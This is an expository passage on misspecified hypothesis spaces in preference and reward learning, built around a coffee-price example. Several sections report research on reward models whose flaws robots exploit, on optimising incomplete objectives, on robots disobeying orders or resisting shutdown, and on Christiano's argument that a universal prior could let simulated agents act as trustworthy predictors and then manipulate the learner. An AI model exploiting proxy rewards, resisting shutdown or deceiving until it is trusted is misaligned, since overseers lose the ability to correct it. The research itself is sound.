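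In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate sought the exact conditions under which each standard choice model still leads to the right reward function when people depart from it. Their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), examines how far behaviour can depart from a model before the error in the inferred reward exceeds a given size. It concludes that very mild departures can cause very large errors, so a choice model that looks nearly right doesn't guarantee a nearly right reward function. The result doesn't establish how often such errors will occur.

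### Missing features and superfluous ones

A designer who is unsure whether weekends matter can leave the feature out or put it in. Either choice could be wrong, and Milli and colleagues compared the two mistakes in a simulation. A person gives a robot orders, and the robot decides whether to follow them. The robot has ten possible actions at each step, each described by ten features, and the person's utility is a weighted sum of the features. The person usually orders a good action but sometimes errs, as the Boltzmann rule describes. The robot estimates the weights from all the orders so far and takes the best action under that estimate, even if the person ordered something else.

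The measure of success is how much more reward the person gets from this robot than from one that always obeys. With the right features, the robot starts to correct the person's mistakes as it learns, and the extra reward rises to its maximum. Superfluous features slow this down, but the extra reward still reaches the same level, because the robot's space still contains the true weights, with zeros for the irrelevant features. If the robot lacks relevant features, the person can end up with less reward than from a robot that always obeys.

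Superfluous features also make a robot follow orders more often than it would with the right features, while missing features make it follow them less often. This affects whether it accepts being switched off. Milli and colleagues conclude that it is far better to err towards too many features.

In the coffee example, too, an assistant that allows for a separate weekend price needs about 23 more observations, by the earlier bound, if the person has one price all week. But if the person pays more at weekends, an assistant that doesn't allow for a separate price can't make up for the omission with any number of observations.

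But superfluous features were easier to handle in the simulation than they may be in practice. Milli and colleagues drew the values of these features independently of the relevant ones, so the robot could learn at every step that they made no difference. The robot also kept facing the same kinds of choices it had learned from. In real data, features often occur together, and a machine that acts on what it has learned may bring about situations unlike any in its training.

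### Optimising an incomplete utility function

Omitting a feature does more damage when the machine has the power to change it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine whose objective includes only some of them. The person always wants more of each attribute, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one means less of another.

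Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content online. Its designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the total value is the sum of the four. Because attention is limited, the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. If none of the attributes can fall below zero, the best result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. Diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so suppose the system maximises only revenue and engagement. It ends up with about 7.1 of each and nothing of the other two, for a total of about 14. In the paper's simulation, the total value rises at first, then levels off and falls below where it started, whichever two attributes the objective includes.

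The loss can be much larger if the omitted attributes can fall further. Their main theorem gives two conditions under which optimising any fixed, incomplete objective eventually makes the person worse off by any given amount. The first is, roughly, that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, if each further gain in an attribute is worth less relative to the resources it takes, and a few technical conditions are met. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. Under these conditions, the result holds however the machine searches for improvements, because it can give up any unit of an omitted attribute to gain more of something its objective counts.

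Being uncertain about the utility function doesn't help if every hypothesis leaves out the same attribute. Ramachandran and Amir showed that a learner that expects no more evidence should act on the average of its hypotheses. If none of them includes the taste of the coffee, their average won't either. An assistant that knows only about price and cup size, choosing among all the cafés in town, will tend to pick one that charges less because it buys cheaper beans.

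The theorem is about the limit of optimisation, so a weak optimiser may stop while the person is still gaining. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that some changes to the set-up remove the problem. If the machine keeps all omitted attributes at their current levels, every gain on its objective is a real gain, but it is hard to build a machine that preserves things nobody has listed. The person can also regularly replace the objective with one that covers whatever matters most at that point. This works if the machine doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often the person steps in. Combining the two methods leads to the best possible outcome in their model, but the person must keep noticing which omitted attribute has become important.

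### Reward models that learn the wrong feature

One way to avoid harmful omissions is to include every feature the machine can measure and use the data to learn which ones matter. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this approach in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They trained *reward models*, neural networks that learn from comparisons to score behaviour, for three simulated robot tasks: touching a target with a two-jointed arm, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They generated the preferences from a known reward function and gave the networks everything this function depended on, along with features it didn't use. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

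| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Each reward model learned from 52,326 comparisons. On new comparisons of the same kind, it nearly always scored the better behaviour higher, but it also scored the unsuccessful robot trained on its learned reward above the successful robot trained on the true reward. The failure therefore came from the learned reward, not the later training.

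The reaching arm learned to spin very fast. High speeds were weakly correlated with high rewards in the training data, so an arm that spins much faster than any in the data collects a large reward. In the feeding task, nearly all the examples approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward reducing the spoon's position relative to the mouth, counted as positive in front and negative behind, when it should have learned to reward reducing the distance. Both rules favour the same movements until the spoon reaches the mouth. After that, the learned reward keeps rising as the spoon moves behind the person's head.

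Removing the irrelevant features greatly improved the reaching arm's performance, which had fallen almost linearly as more were added. It helped little with feeding, where the misleading feature was the spoon's relative position. The true reward depended on that feature, so a designer who listed only relevant features would still have had this problem.

Making the network larger didn't reliably help either. Only the feeding task, which had the largest dataset, improved steadily with size. With just 780 comparisons, larger networks did worse. In one case, a network with three layers of 256 units came closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the kind of behaviour in its training data (a distance of 0.21 against 0.23, where zero means equivalent). But on the behaviour that the robots went on to produce, the larger network was further from the true reward (0.71 against 0.60).

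Missing information still caused the more drastic failure. In one version of the feeding task, a robot trained on the learned reward succeeded 97% of the time. When Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward model, success fell to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so the information was necessary for learning what the person wanted but not for doing it.

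These results qualify Milli and colleagues' advice without reversing it. Suppose the café plays music only at weekends. The weekday and weekend prices are then equally consistent with a person who will pay more at weekends and one who will pay more for music, and another year of the same data won't separate the two explanations. A Bayesian assistant with both features would keep both explanations, weighted by their prior probabilities, whereas training a single network produces one scoring rule that may depend on either feature. If the assistant then seeks out cafés with music on a Tuesday, it is acting on a guess. One Saturday without music could resolve this by giving strong evidence about which feature matters, but no Saturday could do so if the space contained neither feature.

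*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a similar confusion in the game CoinRun, where the coin was always on the right in the training levels. Programs trained on these levels could learn to pursue running to the right instead of getting the coin.

Developers of language models face the same difficulty when they train reward models on people's comparisons of answers. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as length, use of lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. The reward models preferred the answer with more of the feature in over 60% of cases, and disagreed with people about 40% of the time. Further training on examples designed to break the link between these features and quality reduced the disagreement from 39% to about 33%. The improvement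 is modest, and researchers must know which features to suspect before they can use this method.

The evidence on reward model size is more encouraging for language models than for Tien and colleagues' robots. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one large reward model in place of human judges and trained others, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. Optimising answers against an imitation first raised and then lowered the score the large model gave them, but that score peaked higher with larger imitations. The difference may arise because the language models had already learned a great deal from text, while Tien and colleagues' networks began from random weights. In either case, accuracy on held-out comparisons is weak evidence that a reward model is safe to optimise.

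### Noticing that every hypothesis is wrong

Bayes' rule only moves probability between hypotheses, so the assistant is nearly certain about £3.57 because other single prices fit worse, and £3.57 may itself fit badly. To find out whether any hypothesis is adequate, a learner has to check how well the best one predicts behaviour.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) built such a test into Bayes' rule. The robot learns β together with the feature weights instead of fixing it in advance. If some hypothesis explains the person's behaviour, the posterior favours that hypothesis with a high β. If the behaviour looks irrational under every hypothesis, the posterior moves to the lowest values of β, where all behaviour is about equally likely, and spreads out over the hypotheses. The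 robot can then stop and ask, or ignore the input instead of learning something false from it.

In the experiments, people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot considered 19 combinations of weights on three features: efficiency of movement, distance to the table and distance to a laptop. When 12 people demonstrated keeping the cup away from the laptop, ten of the demonstrations gave high confidence in the right hypothesis. When they demonstrated keeping the cup away from their own bodies, the robot correctly had low confidence in every hypothesis, because distance to the person's body was not among the features.

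When the starting position changed, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop, and from such a demonstration the robot wrongly became confident that the person cared about the laptop. The test could also raise a false alarm. When people were asked to keep the cup close to the table, they lowered it gradually, while the mathematically best path lowers it at once and then slides it along. A single demonstration therefore looked erratic even though the robot had the right feature. With all 12 demonstrations together, the robot found the right hypothesis.

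Bobu and colleagues also ran a study in which 12 people pushed the arm to correct it as it moved. When the correction concerned a feature the robot lacked, a robot that estimated its confidence ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour than one with a fixed β. When the robot had the feature, there was no significant difference. Participants also noticed less unwanted learning in the robot that estimated its confidence, but they didn't rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. That makes sense, because a robot can detect that its features don't explain a correction without being able to work out what the person meant.

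Milli and colleagues proposed a different check. Almost any single order is the best one under some set of weights if the robot has enough features, but many orders can't be best under any weights if it has too few. For example, if the only feature is price, and a coffee's value rises or falls in proportion to it, the robot can make sense of someone who orders the cheapest coffee or the most expensive, but not someone who orders one in the middle. The robot obeys the first ten orders, estimates the weights from each one separately, and checks whether those weights would have led it to do what the person ordered. If they often wouldn't have, it probably lacks a feature, so it goes on obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the original one when features were missing, and equally well when they weren't. The drawback is that it doesn't correct the person's mistakes during the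 first ten orders.

Neither test distinguishes a missing feature from a wrong choice model, a limitation Bobu and colleagues acknowledge in theirs. The assistant that settled on £3.57 sees daily errors of about 90p, but a careless person with one price could produce errors of the same size. The timing of the errors reveals the weekend effect. The person's figure is 57p below the estimate on every weekday and £1.43 above it on every weekend day. If the figures had nothing to do with the day, the chance that the eight highest in four weeks would all fall on weekend days would be about one in three million. Checking for this pattern takes no extra effort from the person, provided the assistant recorded the dates.

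The check becomes less convincing as the number of candidate features grows. An assistant that tried all of the roughly one million combinations of twenty yes-or-no features could have as much as a one-in-three chance of finding an equally strong pattern by accident. It would need to confirm the pattern with data from later weeks before relying on it.

Very flexible spaces create the opposite difficulty, because they can hide what they leave out. The hourly space can fit a separate price to every hour observed, so nothing the person does looks irrational, even if their price depends on how they slept and not on the hour. Bobu and colleagues say that detecting a gap in an expressive space therefore takes a lot of varied data, so that no single wrong hypothesis can explain all of it. No method based on fit can detect a gap that hasn't yet affected behaviour, so £3 fits perfectly if the assistant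 has watched only on weekdays.

### Adding the missing feature

An assistant that suspects its hypothesis space leaves something out can ask a person the reasons for a choice. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Chandrayee Basu, Mukesh Singhal and Anca Dragan (2018) asked people to compare two robot behaviours and say which feature mattered most to their answer. The robot treated both answers as evidence about the reward function and learned faster than from comparisons alone. In the example of the café with weekend music, asking once whether the music or the day made the difference could resolve an ambiguity that remained after a year of purchases.

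The drawback is that each comparison needs a second question, and the person has to pick an answer from a list the designer wrote. Someone who pays more when they have slept badly can't say so if the list offers only music and weekends as reasons, and forcing them to choose one would mislead the assistant. An "other" option would at least show that the list is missing something.

People can also be wrong about their reasons. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly all of them denied that it had affected their choice when asked. An assistant that relied on their explanations would have left out the feature that best predicted their choices. It isn't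 clear that this would be a mistake, since few people want an assistant to act on their tendency to choose the item on the right.

When the feature isn't on any list, the person can teach it. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, had people show a robot a path of states that started with a lot of the missing feature and ended with very little. To teach closeness to a laptop, someone moves the robot's arm from directly above the laptop to well away from it. A neural network then learns to score states so that the score falls along the path, and the robot adds this score to its reward function. Every earlier state has more of the feature than every later one, so a path with 20 states yields 190 comparisons.

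Tien and colleagues provide separate evidence that supplying a ready-made feature helps. In the itch-scratching task, the network had all the measurements it needed to detect a proper scratching motion, but it failed to combine them, even with more data, a larger network and no irrelevant features. When they added a single feature that recorded whether the robot had scratched, performance rose dramatically. The space of possible networks already included ones that could compute this feature from the measurements, so a space can contain the right hypothesis and still be inadequate in practice if the learner is unlikely to find it.

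Teaching is more demanding than answering a question. People have to know what the robot is missing and be able to vary it while keeping other things roughly the same, or the network may learn the wrong scale, just as the robot confused the laptop with the person's body. A person can easily move a cup away from a laptop, but demonstrating tiredness to an assistant would be hard. The person could instead rank six hours of a day from most to least tired, which gives 15 comparisons. But if the assistant's only data are the time and the price, it can't learn a scale of tiredness without another source of information, such as a sleep tracker or a daily question.

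Each feature added this way also makes the space harder to learn. Adding music to the weekday/weekend space, and letting the two features combine freely, doubles the number of separate maximum prices from two to four and raises the earlier bound from 77 observations to 123. With five yes-or-no features, there are 32 prices and the bound is about 770 observations, which is more than two years of daily offers.

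## Giving complex hypotheses less weight instead of excluding them

A designer who doesn't know whether weekends matter can put all three coffee spaces into one prior. Suppose the assistant gives each space a third of the prior and divides it equally among the hypotheses in that space. A single price then has a weight of 1/30, a pair of weekday and weekend prices has 1/300, and an hourly list has 1/(3 × 10^168). A hypothesis that belongs to more than one space gets the sum of its weights.

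To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the person reports their exact maximum whenever the assistant asks. The assistant asks about seven different hours, and the person answers £3 for each of the five weekday hours and £5 for each of the two weekend hours.

| Space | Probability of these seven answers | Posterior probability of the space |
|---|---|---|
| One-price | 0 | 0 |
| Weekday/weekend | 1/100 | 99.999% |
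| Hourly | 1/10,000,000 | 0.001% |

No single price fits all seven answers, but exactly one of the hundred weekday/weekend hypotheses does. In the hourly space each answer had a one-in-ten chance, so the seven together had a one-in-ten-million chance. The three spaces started with equal weight, and the weekday/weekend space is now 100,000 times as probable as the hourly space. For a weekend hour it has never asked about, the assistant now gives £5 a probability of more than 99.99%, compared with 10% if it had used the hourly space alone.

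In this version, the assistant falls back on the hourly space too easily. If one of the five weekday answers had been £4, the probability of both simpler spaces would have dropped to zero, leaving only the hourly space, and the assistant would again know nothing about any hour it hadn't asked about. The prior needs something between a perfect pattern and no pattern. The designer could add a fourth space, with the same weight as the others, in which each hour has a 90% chance of following a weekday/weekend pattern and a 10% chance of having its own price, drawn at random from the ten. After the one stray £4, this space would be more than 500 times as probable as the hourly space, and the assistant would still assign a probability of about 91% to a price of £3 in the next weekday hour.

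### Why flexibility carries a penalty

The probability that a space *H* gives to the observations *D* before the learner has seen them is its *marginal likelihood*:

$$P(D \mid H) = \sum_{u \in H} P(D \mid u)\,P(u \mid H)$$

The marginal likelihood of a hypothesis space is the likelihood averaged over its hypotheses, weighted by their prior probabilities within the space. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds between two spaces by the ratio of their marginal likelihoods.

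The result in the table comes from how each space spreads its probability, with no added penalty for complexity. Seven questions with ten possible answers each allow ten million sets of answers, and each space has a total probability of one to divide among them. The one-price space divides it among ten sets, the weekday/weekend space among a hundred, and the hourly space equally among all ten million. A space that can fit almost any set of answers therefore gives little probability to the set actually observed. Each further answer that fits the weekend pattern multiplies the weekday/weekend space's lead over the hourly space by ten.

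When people make errors, the more flexible space usually fits the data better, and the penalty has to be weighed against that better fit. David MacKay's *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992) approximates the marginal likelihood as the probability of the data under the best-fitting hypothesis times an "Occam factor". For each unknown number, this factor is roughly the range of values that remain plausible given the data, divided by the range the prior allowed.

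In the choice model from the last section, each reported figure is the maximum plus a normal error with a standard deviation of £1. Here, every price from £0 to £10 is equally likely beforehand. The best pair of prices makes the same seven figures about 17 times as probable as the best single price does, but the pair has a second number to fit, so its Occam factor is nearly five times smaller. The odds in favour of separate weekend prices are therefore only about 3.7 to 1 after the first week, rising to about 45 to 1 after a second identical week. An assistant with only the one-price space would have become more confident in £3.57 over those two weeks.

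If the person instead reports £3 every day, the odds favour a single price by about 5 to 1 after one week and 7 to 1 after two. The odds for a distinction that matters grow exponentially with the number of observations, while the odds against one that doesn't matter grow only with the square root of that number. Rejecting the distinction slowly does little harm, because by then the assistant will have learned that the two prices are nearly equal.

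### What each extra bit costs

The earlier bound for finite spaces allowed every hypothesis the same chance of misleading the learner. With unequal weights, the learner can allow hypothesis *h* a chance of δ*P*(*h*). These chances add up to no more than δ. The rest of the argument is the same as before, so a learner can trust a hypothesis that has fitted all *m* offers so far once

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

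To reach 90% accuracy with 95% confidence, a learner using the mixed prior needs 64 observations if a single price fits, 87 if a weekday/weekend pair does, and about 3,900 if an hourly list does. Knowing the right space in advance would save only about 11 observations in each case, so including all three spaces guards against choosing the wrong one with little extra data.

The designer can base each hypothesis's weight on the length of its description. Suppose every hypothesis is written as a string of bits, in a code where no hypothesis's string is the beginning of another's. If a hypothesis of *L* bits gets a weight of 2<sup>−L</sup>, the weights sum to at most one. This weighting is a *simplicity prior*. In the formula above, each extra bit adds ln 2 / ε to the number of observations needed, or about seven at 90% accuracy.

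People also make mistakes that no hypothesis fits. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives a version of the bound that allows for them. Let *R̂*(*h*) be the hypothesis's error rate on *n* observed cases and *R*(*h*) its expected error rate on new ones. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{L(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Keeping the square-root term at 0.1 now takes about 35 more observations for each extra bit. The bound holds for any code fixed before the data arrive, even if the learner didn't use that code to choose its hypothesis. If the code suits the person badly, the guarantee is still valid but too loose to be useful.

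Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, presents a guarantee for forecasts that doesn't assume that offers are random or that any of the hypotheses is true. A forecast's log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The mixture gives any sequence of events at least *w* times the probability that a hypothesis with weight *w* gives it, so the mixture's total loss exceeds that hypothesis's by at most −log *w*. For a weekday/weekend hypothesis with a weight of 1/300, the excess is at most about 8.2 bits, however many forecasts the assistant makes.

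### Which hours belong together

The mixture found the weekend quickly because the designer had included only one way of dividing the week. Suppose instead that any set of hours may form the "weekend", with one price inside the set and another outside it, and that all 2^168 sets start out equally likely. After the same seven answers, the assistant knows that the two prices are £3 and £5. But for any unseen hour, whether on Saturday or Tuesday, half of the divisions that still fit put it with the £3 hours and half with the £5 hours, so the assistant can't tell which price is more likely.

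This space has fewer than 10^53 hypotheses, far fewer than the hourly space, but the assistant still can't generalise from one hour to another. Lowering the weight of the whole space wouldn't help, because the problem is that the hypotheses within it are weighted equally. If the prior also includes the ordinary weekday/weekend space with the same weight, that space leads by 64 to 1 after seven answers, and the lead doubles with each further answer that fits. It gains this lead only because someone singled out Saturday and Sunday beforehand.

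Under a simplicity prior, the number of observations needed to learn a pattern depends on the choice of vocabulary. A list stating whether each hour of the week belongs to the set takes 168 bits, which adds more than 1,100 observations to the first bound. If the code has a vocabulary of 32 named parts of the week, "weekend" takes five bits and adds about 35. A nurse who rests for two days after every four on shift has a pattern just as regular as the weekend, but it takes a long description in a code that has only calendar terms.

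Nelson Goodman raised the general problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He defined "grue" to apply to things that are examined before a certain time and found to be green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before that time is both green and grue. The evidence therefore supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although they make different predictions about emeralds examined later.

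The coffee drinker's choices also fit grue-like preferences. Let a "shiftend" day be a Saturday or Sunday until the end of 2026 and a Tuesday or Wednesday from then on. Everything the person has done so far fits £5 at shiftends as well as it fits £5 at weekends. "Shiftend" looks more complicated because its definition mentions a date, but that depends on which words we start with. Let "shiftmid" mean Tuesdays and Wednesdays until the end of 2026 and Saturdays and Sundays afterwards. Someone who grew up with these two words would need a date to define a weekend, which would be a shiftend until the end of 2026 and a shiftmid from then on.

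Goodman's answer was that people should project the predicates that they and others have often projected successfully in the past, which he called *entrenched*. This is a disappointing justification of induction, since it seems to make good reasoning depend on the history of a language, but it is more promising for a preference learner. A word that people already use is more likely to pick out something that affects what they want. "Weekend" does so because employers, schools and cafés organise themselves around weekends. Favouring entrenched words will still fail for the nurse's rest days unless the learner's vocabulary also contains "day off".

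### Universal priors

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that seems to avoid choosing a vocabulary, because it includes every pattern that a computer could produce. Its definition uses a universal computer, one that can imitate any other, whose input bits come from coin flips. The prior probability of a sequence is the probability that the computer's output begins with that sequence. A particular program of *L* bits comes up with probability 2<sup>−L</sup>, so sequences that short programs can produce get more weight. For the coffee drinker, the sequence could be the most they would pay for a coffee in each successive hour. A short program with a clock can produce "£3, or £5 at weekends", but a program that produces a patternless list has to contain the list.

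The prior gives some weight to every computable probability rule, so its forecasts converge on the right ones whenever such a rule generates the data. It can handle dated hours, which the uniform prior could not, as long as a program describes how the price depends on the date.

Choosing a universal computer raises the same problem as choosing a vocabulary, because a computer built to treat shiftends as basic is as universal as any other. One universal computer can run another's programs with the help of a translator, so description lengths on the two differ by at most the translator's length. This *invariance theorem* is the usual reason for calling the prior objective. But even with a 1,000-bit translator, the first bound allows a difference of about 7,000 observations, or 19 years of daily offers. Sterkenburg points out that for two fixed computers the description length per observation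 agrees in the long run, but that for any given sequence one can choose two computers whose description lengths differ by any desired amount.

Nobody can compute Solomonoff's prior exactly either. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that any computable prediction method must fail on some simple sequence. He constructed the sequence by running the method at each step and making the next event one that the method gave a probability of at most one half. A computer can therefore generate the sequence, but the method never learns to predict it. Solomonoff's prior avoids this failure only because its forecasts aren't computable. Researchers can approximate it by limiting the length and running time of the programs, but every such approximation loses the guarantee that made the prior attractive.

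Sterkenburg also doubts that the prior works because it favors simplicity. The proof of convergence requires only that every hypothesis have some weight, and mixing the hypotheses with any computable set of positive weights gives the same family of priors. He concludes that the advice to approximate universal prediction amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible, and that designers would do better to think hard about their method's bias. This seems right for learning a person's preferences from a few dozen choices, because convergence is guaranteed only in the long run and conclusions drawn from so few choices depend almost entirely on the weights.

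Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has a different worry, that beings simulated by some of the short programs could manipulate the learner. A program that simulates a simple, lawful universe may need very few bits. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells with simple rules, as an example of how much complexity can come from a short description. If such a universe runs long enough, beings with goals may evolve in it and spread. A few more bits can specify the place in that universe from which the program reads its output. Beings who worked out that someone elsewhere was using a universal prior could then control what appears there. They would have a reason to predict accurately until the learner trusted the program, then change the output to suit themselves.

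Like a grue hypothesis, such a program would match everything the coffee drinker has done so far and diverge later, but the simulated beings would choose the divergence to suit their own ends. Programs that describe the person directly also fit the data, so this is a problem only if the simulated beings' program gets more weight. Christiano argues that it might, because intelligent beings could work out a better prior than random programs provide, for instance by ruling out worlds in which no one would exist to make predictions. He thinks the theoretical obstacle is large but is unsure how serious the problem would be in practice. The problem can't arise in a prior over coffee prices, where the hypotheses are too simple to simulate anyone, but it is a reason to be careful with hypothesis spaces rich enough to include programs that reason.

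### Smooth preferences and clusters of contexts

A *Gaussian process* is a prior over functions under which the values at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution. The designer supplies an average and a *kernel*, a formula for how closely the values at two points vary together. Suppose the average price is £4 with a standard deviation of £1.50, and the correlation between two hours is *e*<sup>−d²/8</sup>, where *d* is the number of hours between them. The person then reports a maximum of £6 on Saturday at nine.

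| Hour | Expected maximum | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday at ten | £5.76 | 71p |
| Saturday at eleven | £5.21 | £1.19 |
| Saturday at two | £4.09 | £1.50 |
| Sunday at nine | £4.00 | £1.50 |

Every hour can still have its own price, as in the hourly space, but one observation now also informs the estimates for nearby hours. The number 8 in the formula sets how far this influence extends. A much larger number makes the prior behave like the one-price space, and a much smaller one makes it behave like the hourly space. The assistant can use the marginal likelihood to choose the number.

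Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani applied such a prior to comparisons in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2005). Their method puts a Gaussian process prior on an unobserved utility function over items and assumes that a person picks the item whose utility, plus a normally distributed error, is higher. A choice between two items also shifts the estimated utility of similar items the person has never compared.

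The table also shows that the assistant learned nothing about Sunday morning from Saturday morning, because the kernel depends only on the time between them. The designer could fix this by adding a term that links hours at the same time of day, or one that links hours that share a day type. The kernel specifies which contexts a Gaussian process treats as alike, and a grue-like kernel is as mathematically valid as any other.

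A *Dirichlet process* can model contexts that fall into distinct groups when the number of groups is unknown. In the simplest version, each new hour joins an existing group with probability proportional to the number of hours already in it, or starts a new group with probability proportional to a constant α. Each new group gets its own randomly drawn price. With α at 1, the expected number of groups is about six for the 168 hours of the week, and only about 14 if every hour in fifty years is a separate context. The number of prices to learn therefore grows far more slowly than the number of contexts.

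After the seven answers, with one group for each price, the eighth hour joins the £3 group with probability 5/8, joins the £5 group with probability 2/8, and starts a new group with probability 1/8. These probabilities are the same for a Saturday as for a Tuesday. For the day to affect them, each group needs a profile of features as well as a price. Suppose the assistant also learns how often each group's hours fall at a weekend, starting from a uniform prior. The probability that an unseen weekend hour joins the £5 group then rises from 25% to about 55%. The rise is limited because the assistant has seen only two hours from that group. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Jaedeug Choi and Kee-Eung Kim, 2012) uses the same construction to sort demonstrations by reward function without fixing the number of reward functions in advance.

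### Goals as programs

Many preferences are easier to state as rules than as curves or groups. A *probabilistic grammar* builds such rules step by step and gives each step a probability. For example, a price rule could be a constant with probability 0.6, or "if a condition holds, then one price rule, otherwise another" with probability 0.4. If there are ten constants and eight conditions, all equally likely, the rule "£3" has a prior probability of 0.06, and the rule "if it is a weekend, £5, otherwise £3" has 0.00018. Longer rules automatically get less weight because every extra condition adds steps. Here each extra condition divides the probability by about 333, which requires about 58 more observations by the first bound. Rules can be nested without limit, so the grammar can include a price for cold weekend mornings without listing every combination of features in advance.

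We need data on people's real goals to know how well such a grammar describes them. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) asked people to invent single-player games with a scoring system, set in a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys. They translated 98 of the games by hand into programs that score a record of someone's behaviour. For example, a game might award a point for each ball thrown into a bin.

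Davidson and colleagues counted 126 different structures in the games' programs, ignoring which objects each game used. The five most common structures made up 47.5% of all occurrences, while half of the 126 appeared only once. This supports a prior that favours familiar parts without excluding unfamiliar ones. A learner that gave zero probability to structures it had not already seen would probably miss part of the next person's game.

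Length alone was not enough to tell plausible goals from implausible ones. Sampling programs from the grammar alone gave Davidson and colleagues much worse results than their full model, which also learned to score how human-like a program was. The score used 89 features, including whether the parts of a game related to each other and whether its actions were physically feasible. For example, a program for stacking balls would be no longer than one for stacking blocks, but nobody in the study proposed stacking balls.

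A hundred other people then rated the games. Their ratings did not differ significantly between human games and generated games of a similar type. Generated games of types that no participant had invented scored about 1.4 points lower than human games for human-likeness on a five-point scale. Raters tended to find games with a higher score from the model more fun to play but less creative. The researchers suspect that the model's score favours the most typical games, which would disadvantage people with unusual goals if a learner used the score as a prior.

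Davidson and colleagues suggest using their programs as a prior for inferring goals from behaviour, but they haven't tested this. They excluded two games as too complex to model and six as unclear, so the sample probably understates how complicated people's goals can be. They also acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to write a goal like doing well in school as a program. A preference like a maximum price for coffee is much closer to a game with a score.

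### Keeping the space large

Wilson argues that designers should generally stop restricting hypothesis spaces and rely on soft preferences between hypotheses instead. His main illustration is a polynomial with many terms and a penalty that grows with the power of each term. The fitted curve bends when the data do, but it is a line when the data lie on a line, because the higher terms would then add more penalty than they would remove in error. In tests on three problems with training sets of different sizes, a 15th-order polynomial with this penalty did as well as or better than both a plain 15th-order polynomial and a quadratic.

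Wilson uses the example to argue that, contrary to a common reading, the marginal likelihood does not penalise large models as such. A standard textbook by Christopher Bishop gives that impression by showing it favouring a polynomial of intermediate order, but Wilson attributes this result to a prior that lets every coefficient vary equally. With a prior that keeps the coefficients of higher-order terms small, the marginal likelihood could favour a polynomial of any order.

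The coffee drinker's 168 prices can work the same way. Suppose each hour's price is the sum of a base for the week, an adjustment for the day type and an adjustment for that hour, with standard deviations of £2, £1 and 30p around an average of £4. The prior allows every hourly list, including those with pence. Yet after five weekday answers of £3 and two weekend answers of £5, it predicts £4.96 for an unseen weekend hour, with a standard deviation of 37p. The original hourly space failed because its prices were independent, and having 168 of them did no harm by itself.

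Wilson also cites work in which researchers made a neural network favor symmetry without requiring it. In one of his examples, the network favors treating a molecule the same way however it is rotated. When the data were fully symmetric, such a network often did as well as one that required symmetry, and when the symmetry was only approximate, it did much better. This is the strongest part of his case when applied to human preferences. A person who will usually pay one price on weekdays but pays more before an exam is approximately regular, and a hard restriction to regular patterns would always get the exam week wrong.

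The objection is that a soft preference for simplicity still has to be the right one. Wilson answers the no-free-lunch theorem by saying that both real data and trained neural networks lean towards patterns with short descriptions. Sterkenburg notes that every method of prediction corresponds to some way of measuring description length, so every method has some simplicity bias. A designer therefore learns little from being told that a method prefers simple hypotheses without also knowing the language used to measure description length. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reports experiments in which networks with a stronger bias towards simplicity did significantly better on simple targets, but their advantage shrank as the targets became more complex.

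Wilson can reply that his bounds don't depend on the true pattern being simple. Anyone can train a model and calculate a guarantee from its errors and compressed size. He cites one that limits the error of a network with millions of parameters to 16.6% on a standard image test. But that test comes with tens of thousands of training images, and a coffee drinker makes only one choice a day. After 50 observations, a hypothesis that fits them all is guaranteed an error rate below about 32% if it takes 10 bits to describe, but only below about 85% if it takes 100. So with this little data, the guarantee depends heavily on how briefly the designer's language can express the person's preference. The bound also covers only new cases of the same kind as the old ones, and Tien and colleagues' robots failed on behaviour unlike any in their training data.

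### How much complexity people assume and show

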